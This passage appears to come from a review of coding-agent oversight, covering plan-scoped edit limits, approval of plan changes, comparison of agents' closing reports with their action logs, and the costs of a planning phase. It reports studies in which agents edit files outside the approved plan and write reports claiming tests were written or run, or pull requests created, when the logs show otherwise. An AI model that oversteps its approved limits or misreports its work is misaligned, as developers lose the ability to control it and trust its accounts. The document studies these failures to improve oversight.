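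Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of coding tasks. When the system treated every possible edit as a definite claim, all six pairs passed their tests, but the agents always had to take turns. When it checked possible edits only as they came up, three pairs passed. In that mode, it granted seven extensions and blocked two undeclared writes, and each block stopped the agent's run. When the agents took turns without the system, four pairs passed, so the differences could easily be chance. Nikolaev presents the trial only as evidence that the mechanism works as designed.

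The two stopped runs show the problem with a fixed list. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) notes that an agent may find that the correct fix requires editing a file outside its limits. It describes three responses: forbid the edit, have the agent ask a person or another agent for an extension, or let the agent extend its own limits and record why. Forbidding the edit can make a correct fix impossible. If the agent extends its own limits, a reviewer can use the record to find out afterwards what happened, but the user hasn't agreed to the extension.

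### Approval for changes to the plan

One workable compromise is to let the agent change how it does the work, but require approval when a change would expand what it is allowed to access or change, or increase the risk. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A debugging agent may create a new subgoal and choose a new method, but this doesn't give it permission to deploy the code or change passwords. The system rechecks the plan after each change, before any new action takes effect.

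For the login bug, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The approved plan lists auth.ts as the file to change, and the harness blocks edits to any other.
2. The agent finds the fault in session.ts. It stops and submits a change to the plan, with the old step, the new step and the evidence from the code.
3. The harness shows the user the difference between the two versions. The new version adds a file, so the agent waits for an answer.
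4. If the user agrees, the harness adds session.ts to the list and saves the new version of the plan.
5. At the end, the harness compares the changed files with the latest approved version.

If the agent had only found a simpler way to fix the expiry check in auth.ts, it would state the change and continue. If the user had to approve every such change, they might stop reading the requests. One developer in Felder and colleagues' interviews said that constant confirmations had trained them to press Enter without discussing the plan. A user could also approve session.ts in advance as a file the agent might need, as in Nikolaev's second list.

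Dropping a planned test should also need approval, even though it adds no files. Without the test, a faulty fix is more likely to go unnoticed, and missing tests and checks were the most common broken commitments in the Karakeep study.

Nobody has tested this whole procedure. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal.

| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Stating the limits in the prompt | One pilot with 76 tasks and one model, with a large effect |
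| Blocking edits outside a list, with extensions | Six pairs of tasks; the mechanism worked, but its benefit is unknown |
| Requiring evidence for planned checks | 16 implementations with Waypoint and 16 without, which differed in other ways too |
| Pausing to ask before continuing | A comparison of existing tools |
| Showing each change of plan and renewing approval | Proposed by Felder and colleagues, but not tested |

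*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a comparison of existing tools across about 7,500 runs. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, took unrequested actions much less often than the more permissive Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The tools differ in many other ways, so pausing to ask may not be the only reason.

Even a complete version of this procedure would miss some departures from the plan within an approved file. Agents broke two commitments under Waypoint, and one was a departure of this kind. A developer had asked for the server to decide the order of a list, and the accepted plan explicitly ruled out setting it in the browser after the page loaded, but the agent set it there anyway. Checking changes against a list of permitted files wouldn't catch this, so the developer would need a test for that particular commitment or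 a reviewer who compares the code with the plan.

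## Does the agent's own account show where it left the plan?

A developer who returns to a finished task may read the agent's closing report first. Suppose the developer approved the five-step plan for the login bug: run the failing tests, read auth.ts and its tests, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix auth.ts, and run the full suite. The agent runs the three failing tests, reads the files, edits auth.ts, and reruns the three tests, which now pass. It then renames a function in format.ts. Its report reads, "I wrote a test that reproduces the bug, fixed auth.ts and ran the full suite."

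The agent described its work as if it had followed the plan, but it wrote no new test, never ran the full test suite, and changed a file outside the plan.

### How much of the work a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied reports from real work in 5,851 recorded sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe in *SWE-chat* (2026). The open-source developers in the collection chose to have their sessions logged, so they are probably keener users of these tools than most. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

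A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first extracted the intended actions from the agent's prose and the claims about finished work from its closing report. The researchers then reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of their six broad action types so they could compare them.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log, but this figure mostly reflects how short reports are. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most four of the 59 actions, or 7%. If an agent edits auth.ts six times and reports "fixed auth.ts", the method counts only one of those edits as reported.

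The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. They again used Haiku as the reader and told it to list only the actions the report implied. Its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20 against the log, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in length between the report and the log limits this score too, since a reader who lists one action for each of four claims can score at most 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. A human developer who knows the project might infer more.

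A report that leaves a lot out isn't a useful warning that something went wrong. The reader recovered about as much from reports on sessions that departed from the plan as from reports on other sessions. Reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the actions. Their score is the share of the report's sequence that appears in order in the plan, minus the share that appears in order in the log.

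In the login example, the sequences are:

- Plan: execute, read, write, write, execute
- Log: execute, read, write, execute, write
- Report: write, write, execute

All three of the report's actions appear in order in the plan, but only two do in the log. The score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, so the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was exactly zero, and 39% of scores were positive. But the score rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Suchman's view that people's later accounts make improvised action look planned.

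Part of that correlation is built into the score. The score can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The researchers controlled for sequence lengths, which barely changed the result, but that doesn't remove this effect. Comparing each report with a plan from an unrelated session would help show how much of the drift is real.

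### Short reports and false reports

A report can leave out most of the log and still be true. "I fixed auth.ts, and the three failing tests now pass" omits every file the agent read, but the developer hardly needs to know about those. Leaving out the change to format.ts matters much more, because the developer never agreed to it. The measure of omitted actions treats the two omissions alike. A report that describes 58 real actions is still false if it also describes a test run that never happened.

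Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but that part of their method failed its check. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple rules couldn't match. When they judged 99 of those claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 55 (kappa = 0.185). The model accepted far too many of the agents' claims, marking 66 as supported when the researchers marked only 36.

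The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about how often reports are false. The method marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but they report this figure only as a description. The 99 claims can't be used to estimate a better rate, because the researchers chose them to cover the model's different verdicts. The researchers also don't claim that agents intend to mislead. Their other main use of a model, extracting the plan's steps, passed its check with an F1 of 0.81.

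In one hand-checked case, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command that would create one.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on truthfulness, using sessions from the same collection. One researcher compared 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded them, and another verified the results. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That count includes reports from agents that followed their instructions but claimed more than their checks had established, so it doesn't show how many reports hide a departure from a plan.

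The researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent had to add a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. It updated a form and the server code, the project built successfully, and it reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

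Other studies use narrower definitions and find far fewer problems. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. Its automatic score missed almost half of the mismatches that people found in a validation sample, and it didn't check claims against a log of test runs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) did use the log, in 18 short runs for each of 14 combinations of model and harness. It looked for agents that claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Most combinations never did any of these, while Gemini CLI did so in five runs and Claude Code in two.

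Admissions of incomplete work may be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build and improve other agents, nine final reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but a reviewer with limited time should probably check claims of success first.

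### When words and edits disagree

Developers might also use the statements an agent makes between the plan and the final result as a guide to what it will do. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested this with refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). A simulated user asked Codex or Claude Code ten times in a row to keep refactoring a Java program, without saying what to change. The 60 programs were chosen to leave little room for improvement.

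A keyword detector searched the agent's reasoning and replies for statements that no more work was needed. On the 50 smaller programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still edited the code in 36% of the turns where it made such a statement, Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%, GPT-5.4 in 16%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in 4%. On ten larger student projects, Opus 4.8 did so in 72% of such turns.

Those percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers tested the detector by counting a flagged turn as correct if it contained no edits, and 72% of flagged turns met that standard. The other 28%, about 167 turns, count as errors in that test but as contradictions in the main result. In some of these turns the agent may have contradicted itself. In others, the detector may have misread a phrase, or the agent may have made one last edit and then truthfully written that nothing more was needed. The published figures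 don't separate these cases, so someone would have to read the turns to tell them apart.

The edits themselves are firmer evidence. On the smaller programs, Opus 4.8 was the quickest to leave the code unchanged for a turn, at about turn three on average. In the turns after that, it changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained. This wasn't disobedience, because the user kept asking for more, and Jiang and colleagues describe that user as a worst case. But an agent's decision to stop may not last if the user repeats the request.

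An agent can also describe a problem accurately and then not act on it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might ask for print statements while all the existing code used a logging library. Each agent added a feature to every project twice.

| | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol |
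|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs in which the final reply mentioned the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs in which the agent rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code's replies gave the developer a chance to notice the conflict and correct the file. Codex usually didn't warn the developer. When it rewrote existing code, the project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Neither agent was clearly wrong to follow the file, because nobody had told them whether the file or the code was out of date.

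Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code in such conflicts and to report each one. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. Asking agents to report conflicts can therefore work well, but Xu and Wu didn't test whether agents would also report departures from a plan.

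*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a harness that adds a review step to Codex. The step checks whether a change to the planned approach needs further validation, disclosure or the user's approval. The harness also reviews unclear instructions and unsupported conclusions. In five research tasks, Codex disclosed the key issues only with the harness. The tasks were adapted from known problems, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would.

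### What each record can tell a reviewer

In the login example, a reviewer could consult five records.

| Record | What the reviewer can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The developer agreed to a new test, a fix in auth.ts and a full test run | Whether the agent did any of it |
| Closing report | The agent claims to have done all three | Whether the claims are true, and what the agent left out |
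| Action log | The agent ran only the three failing tests, and renamed a function afterwards | Whether the fix is correct |
| Code changes | The agent edited auth.ts and format.ts and added no test | Which tests the agent ran, and when |
| Test results | Three tests passed before the last edit | Whether the final version passes, and whether untested behaviour works |

A reviewer can find the missing test and the extra file by comparing the plan with the code changes, but needs the log to see that the agent skipped the full test run.

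A reviewer who sees the code changes without the plan can easily overlook missing work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested language models as reviewers on patches that left out something necessary. Given only the code changes, a small Llama model accepted all nine faulty patches in one set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the omissions. The full log wasn't the best input for any of the six reviewers tested. Telling the reviewers exactly what was missing helped a lot, but in practice someone has to discover the omission first. An approved plan can help because it lists some of the work that should be there.

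Many more developers check the code than the log. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 56% said they inspected code changes and 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

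Passing tests don't justify that much confidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the first point where the agent's own tests passed. Even when the agent had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed those tests. A result may also come from a different version of the code. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy", although the health check had covered the previous version.

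Reading a whole log takes time, so Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose extracting a short summary that links each item to its step in the log. The summary would list the checks the agent ran after its last edit, their results, and whether each check came from the project or from the agent. It would also flag any check that the agent changed between runs. For the login fix, the summary would show no checks after the last edit, which would give the reviewer a reason to run the full suite before accepting the change. Estes and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such a summary helps reviewers.

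## When is a separate planning phase worth its cost?

A separate planning phase lets the developer catch a wrong assumption before the agent changes anything. Checking the log and the code after a run can reveal a skipped test or an unplanned edit, but by then the agent has already built on any wrong assumption it started with. Planning also takes time on every task, including the many that the agent would have got right anyway. Developers disagree about whether the benefit is worth the time, and the sceptics include people who have built planning tools.

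### What planning first can save

The main argument for planning is that a wrong assumption is easier to correct in a plan than in code. Suppose the agent plans to fix the login bug by editing auth.ts, but the developer knows that session.ts sets the expiry time. The developer can correct the plan by changing one line. If the agent had already written the fix, the developer would have to read it, work out why it was wrong, undo it and start again.

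Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* applies this argument to teams. Without a written plan, colleagues first see an engineer's approach in the finished code. The course includes a sample plan for a page where customers can check their claims. It lists three files, the order of work, the tests and one risk. The claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the page has to store results instead of fetching them each time. A colleague who knows about that limit can add it to a plan in seconds, but if nobody mentions it, the team may not find out until customers use the page.

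Anthropic advises engineers to ask the agent what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives it rejected. It also advises them to keep revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could make the change from the plan alone. That standard is sensible for work that another person or a fresh session will take over, but demanding for a small fix.

In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) describes a workflow settled on after about nine months, in which the central rule is that Claude writes no code until Tane has reviewed and approved a written plan. A developer writing for the newsletter Every recalls skipping an hour of planning because the agent could build a feature in five minutes, then sometimes losing three hours when it didn't work. Cline says it built separate plan and act modes into its coding tool because AI is "eager".

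Planning first can also make it less risky for an agent to explore an unfamiliar project, provided the tool actually blocks edits during planning. It can also let a team use an expensive model for the plan and a cheaper one for the edits. Goussev & Co.'s *opusplan* (2026) describes a Claude Code setting that planned with Opus 4.6 and switched automatically to Sonnet 4.6 when the user left plan mode.

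Using a model with a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that a larger model sometimes needs fewer tokens than a smaller one on a hard problem. Willison also asked whether the strongest models could write more detailed prompts to make up for a small model's weaker judgement. Cat Wu, also of Anthropic, said the team had no hard data on that.

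### What it costs

A separate planning phase uses tokens and keeps the developer waiting while the agent reads the project and writes the plan. The tokens probably cost less than the developer's time. In Felder and colleagues' study of plan review, a whole implementation cost three or four dollars, less than many developers earn in ten minutes. A developer can avoid some of the waiting by running several sessions at once, but then has several plans to read.

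A separate planning phase adds the time it takes to read the plan. The 85 plans in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes about four minutes to read and the longest takes about 22. Checking a plan against the code takes additional time.

A long planning conversation can also interfere with the work that follows. According to a UCSB Library lesson on the coding tool OpenCode, rejected ideas stay in the context when the user switches from planning to building. Starting a new session removes them, but it also removes anything useful that the plan leaves out.

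Planning can also lead a developer to commit to an approach before anyone has tried it. Some facts only emerge when code runs, and plan mode usually prevents or discourages the agent from writing the small experiment that would reveal them.

A more elaborate plan may also lead to a more elaborate program. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes giving 10–15 job candidates the same kind of exercise, such as building a web app that answers questions about uploaded meeting notes, and letting them use any AI tools they liked. The longer candidates spent planning, the longer and more complex their implementation became, a correlation Kellogg calls "almost perfect".

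Kellogg suspects that the user and the agent encourage each other towards impressive technology and neglect facts about the problem, such as who will use the app and how reliable it must be. That is plausible, but the candidates chose how long to plan, so someone who wanted to impress an interviewer with an ambitious design would have spent longer on both phases. Kellogg admits the explanation could be wrong and publishes no measurements. The post's recommendation is to tell the agent more about the problem, not to give up on planning.

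### The case against a separate mode

The most detailed criticism comes from the developer of a failed product. *Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) describes Nuanced, a desktop coding app built on the belief that planning would become the most important part of programming with AI. The app discussed a feature with the user, asked about anything unclear and wrote a specification. It wrote code only after the user had reviewed, revised and approved the specification.

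Early users had little interest in the specifications, which were long and tiring to read. The team responded with Spec Tour, which walked users through the important parts but put even more text on the screen. Nadeem began to ask why anyone needed the full document if they needed a shorter one to use it.

Nadeem also concluded that Nuanced had the order of work wrong, because it made users finish thinking before they had seen anything run. A developer usually understands part of a problem, tries something, learns from the result and changes their mind. Meanwhile, models became better at exploring a project and making reasonable assumptions, so users had fewer decisions to make in a planning tool.

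This is one founder's explanation of one failure, and it includes no usage figures. A new coding app can fail for many other reasons, and Nuanced's specifications may also have been much longer than the plans in other tools. The argument about better models is also incomplete, because a model can make a reasonable assumption that is wrong. In the OpenRefine example, changing both file formats looked reasonable, and only someone who knew that CSV imports had to stay the same could have objected.

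Nadeem objects to plan documents, not to thinking before coding. A plan can give the agent precise instructions, which Nadeem considers nearly obsolete, or help people understand what they are building, which Nadeem thinks matters more than ever. Nadeem argues that a plan document serves the second purpose badly, especially for someone running many agents at once.

Ronacher has a narrower complaint. He asks why a user should have to switch the interface into another mode when they could just ask the model to plan with them. He still plans carefully. He has the agent ask clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and goes back and forth with the agent until he is fairly happy with the resulting Markdown file. He feels more in control when he can see and edit the file before the agent acts on it.

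In practice, Ronacher and Tane are closer than their views on tools might suggest, since both work out an approach in writing before the agent codes. Replit has built something like what Ronacher wants. Its agent often proposes a plan when one would help, without a separate mode, though users who want only a plan should say so. The developer crisu83 would also move planning into the conversation, with the agent adding a step and the user reacting before it adds the next. That would reveal an assumption while it is still easy to change, and the user wouldn't have to approve a long document at the end.

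Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, changed his mind about plan mode, and that has probably had more influence than any of these essays. In a February 2026 interview, he said he used plan mode in about 80% of his sessions, according to Traces' *Summary*. When the hosts of The Light Cone asked whether models might stop needing such explicit prompting within six months, he answered, "Maybe in a month." By June, he had switched entirely from plan mode to auto mode, according to VibeCodeHQ (2026), which cites a video Anthropic published.

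Cherny's reason was that newer models no longer need a planning step. AI Learning's *A Year of Claude Code*, which summarises the same video, adds the argument that a classifier is safer than a person who approves 99% of requests without reading them. That is a good argument against constant permission prompts, but not against reviewing a plan.

Cherny also works in unusual conditions, with many agents and a team that has spent months building automated review. In Willison's interview, Wu said the team can often get a complete feature from a single prompt, but that infrastructure work still needs great care over details. Shihipar said that rewriting a program, long considered a serious mistake, is now a good option if the project has a good test suite. If both are right, wrong starts on well-tested features have become less likely and easier to correct, so planning those features saves less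 work. Much less has changed for work that is hard to test or undo.

### What users do with plans

The best experiment on people reviewing an agent's plans used everyday tasks rather than coding. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant for six such tasks in a simulation. One group only watched. The others could edit the plan, correct the actions during execution, or do both.

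The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Three of the six plans began with faults. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan combined them into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. Each range below covers two groups of participants.

| Task | Quality of the original plan | Quality when users could edit it | Users without editing who trusted the plan |
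|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

The last column follows from the paper's figures on how often trust matched plan quality. People trusted the faulty plans about as often as the good ones. Letting them edit a plan did not make their trust more accurate on any task, and made it less accurate on the alarm task. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

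Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing improved the currency plan slightly and made most of the others worse. This was partly because three plans already had the top score, so editing could not improve them. But the repair plan, which had room to improve, also got worse. Participants who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans.

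Users' help during execution was more consistently useful than their help with planning. In the travel task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the task right for 6% of the people who only watched and 23% of those who could step in during execution. About a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still went wrong.

These results probably don't transfer directly to a developer using a current coding tool. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and the participants were paid volunteers doing tasks that weren't their own. A developer who knows the project should notice more. The study still suggests that a plan can look convincing whether or not it is right, and that people who approve it may gain confidence without checking it.

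Data from real coding sessions show that users steer the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and listed the important decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

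Only 14% of the sessions were mainly about planning a change or understanding existing code, which suggests that many users decide on an approach without devoting a session to it. The figure doesn't measure how often people used plan mode, because someone can plan a change in ordinary conversation or use plan mode briefly in a session that is mostly about building.

The same data offer some support for Kellogg's advice to explain the problem. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions met the strictest standard of success, compared with 28–33% when the user was rated intermediate or better. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value. However, a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

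Few developers seem to publish their plans alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans* searched 36,710 GitHub projects in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in only ten of them. One project had 66 of the files, and one developer contributed 67 across two projects. The study searched only the standard plan folders of three tools, so it missed plans kept elsewhere, including any that stayed on a developer's own computer.

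Of the 85 plans, 78 were committed once and never changed. The agents may have followed them closely, but agents often depart from plans, so probably nobody updated them. Anthropic's course recommends updating the plan in the same commit whenever the implementation departs from it, but these developers seem rarely to have done anything similar.

Of the plan files, 54 listed steps, 46 named the places to change, and 40 included tests or other checks. Only 21 had a section on constraints and design decisions, where a developer would look for a limit such as leaving CSV imports alone. The study recommends that tools include steps, places to change, and checks in every plan by default, which would still leave out constraints.

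### Comparisons with direct execution

SlopCodeBench and Fan and colleagues' harness study come closest to testing plan mode, and in both, planning first brought strong models no clear benefit. But no developer read or corrected the plans in either study, so neither tested the main argument for planning first.

Felder et al. had developers review plans, but every version passed the study's tests, whether or not it was planned, so the test results can't show which versions were better. He et al. compared users who edited plans with users who didn't, but the plans were not for code.

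None of these studies randomly assigned developers to plan mode or direct execution in a current coding tool and measured total time, including reading and rework. Estimates of how much time plan mode saves therefore depend heavily on anecdotes and judgement.

### Three tasks compared

A developer can still make a rough estimate. If making the change itself takes the same time either way, planning saves time on average when:

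planning time < (chance of a wrong start without a plan − chance with one) × time lost to a wrong start

In the Every example, an hour of planning would have to prevent a three-hour debugging session at least one time in three.

The numbers in the next table are invented, and times are in minutes of the developer's attention. The first task is to correct a typo on the login page. The second is to replace an old date library in 40 files of an unfamiliar project. The third is to split the customer name column in a live database into two.

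| | Typo | Refactor | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 3 | 25 | 45 |
| Chance of a wrong start without a plan | 1% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance with a plan | 0.5% | 15% | 4% |
| Time lost to a wrong start | 5 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Average time saved by the plan | Almost 0 | 30 | 72 |
| Net result | Loses 3 | Gains 5 | Gains 27 |

Planning the typo fix is a waste of time. Even if the agent were certain to get it wrong, the developer would notice at once and lose only five minutes. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends skipping the plan if you could describe the change in one sentence.

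The decision is much closer for the refactor. Planning saves time overall only if it lowers the chance of a wrong start by at least 21 percentage points, and nobody has measured whether it does. If the project has good tests and the agent can discard a failed attempt and start again, a wrong start might waste 40 minutes instead of 120. The plan would then take 25 minutes and save only 10. Nadeem, Cherny and Shihipar seem to have this situation in mind. A developer whose tests are poor, or who has to read every changed line, may reasonably decide to plan first.

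A wrong start is less likely in the migration but does far more damage. The agent might split names incorrectly, or remove the old column while another program still reads it. A plan lets the developer ask beforehand what else uses the column, where the backup is and how to reverse the change.

A mistake caught during development takes much less time to fix than one caught later. The developer behind codewithmukesh describes an unplanned change that conflicted with the project's migration history and added a deletion-date column to tables that didn't need it. Undoing it took 30 minutes, so even a plan certain to prevent the mistake would have been worth making only if it took less than 30 minutes.

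Planning may not be the best protection for a live database either. Suppose rehearsing on a copy of the database takes 30 minutes and catches four out of five faults. The table compares the options using the same invented numbers.

| Precaution | Average time, including losses | Chance of a failed live migration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 10% |
| Plan only | 93 | 4% |
| Rehearsal only | 54 | 2% |
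| Plan and rehearsal | 85 | 0.8% |

The rehearsal alone has the lowest average because it tests the migration rather than predicting its effects. But in an average, a rare disaster counts the same as many small delays, even though lost customer data may be impossible to recover. Most teams would probably spend the extra half hour to bring the risk below 1%.

### Conditions that favour each mode

The same questions apply to other tasks.

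| Plan first if | Start in execute mode if |
|---|---|
| You can't predict which parts of the project will change | You could describe the change in a sentence |
| A mistake would be slow, expensive or impossible to undo | You can easily discard the attempt |
| The request leaves open decisions that only you or a colleague can make | The code and its tests already settle the important questions |
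| Reading the code would answer the main uncertainties | Only running something would answer them |
| Someone will read the plan closely enough to object to it | You would approve the plan without reading it |

When some features of a task favor planning first and others favor executing directly, the developer can alternate between the modes. In the date library example, the agent could first convert two of the 40 files on a separate branch and run their tests. If this reveals that the new library handles time zones differently, the developer can then ask for a plan for the other 38 files that accounts for the difference.
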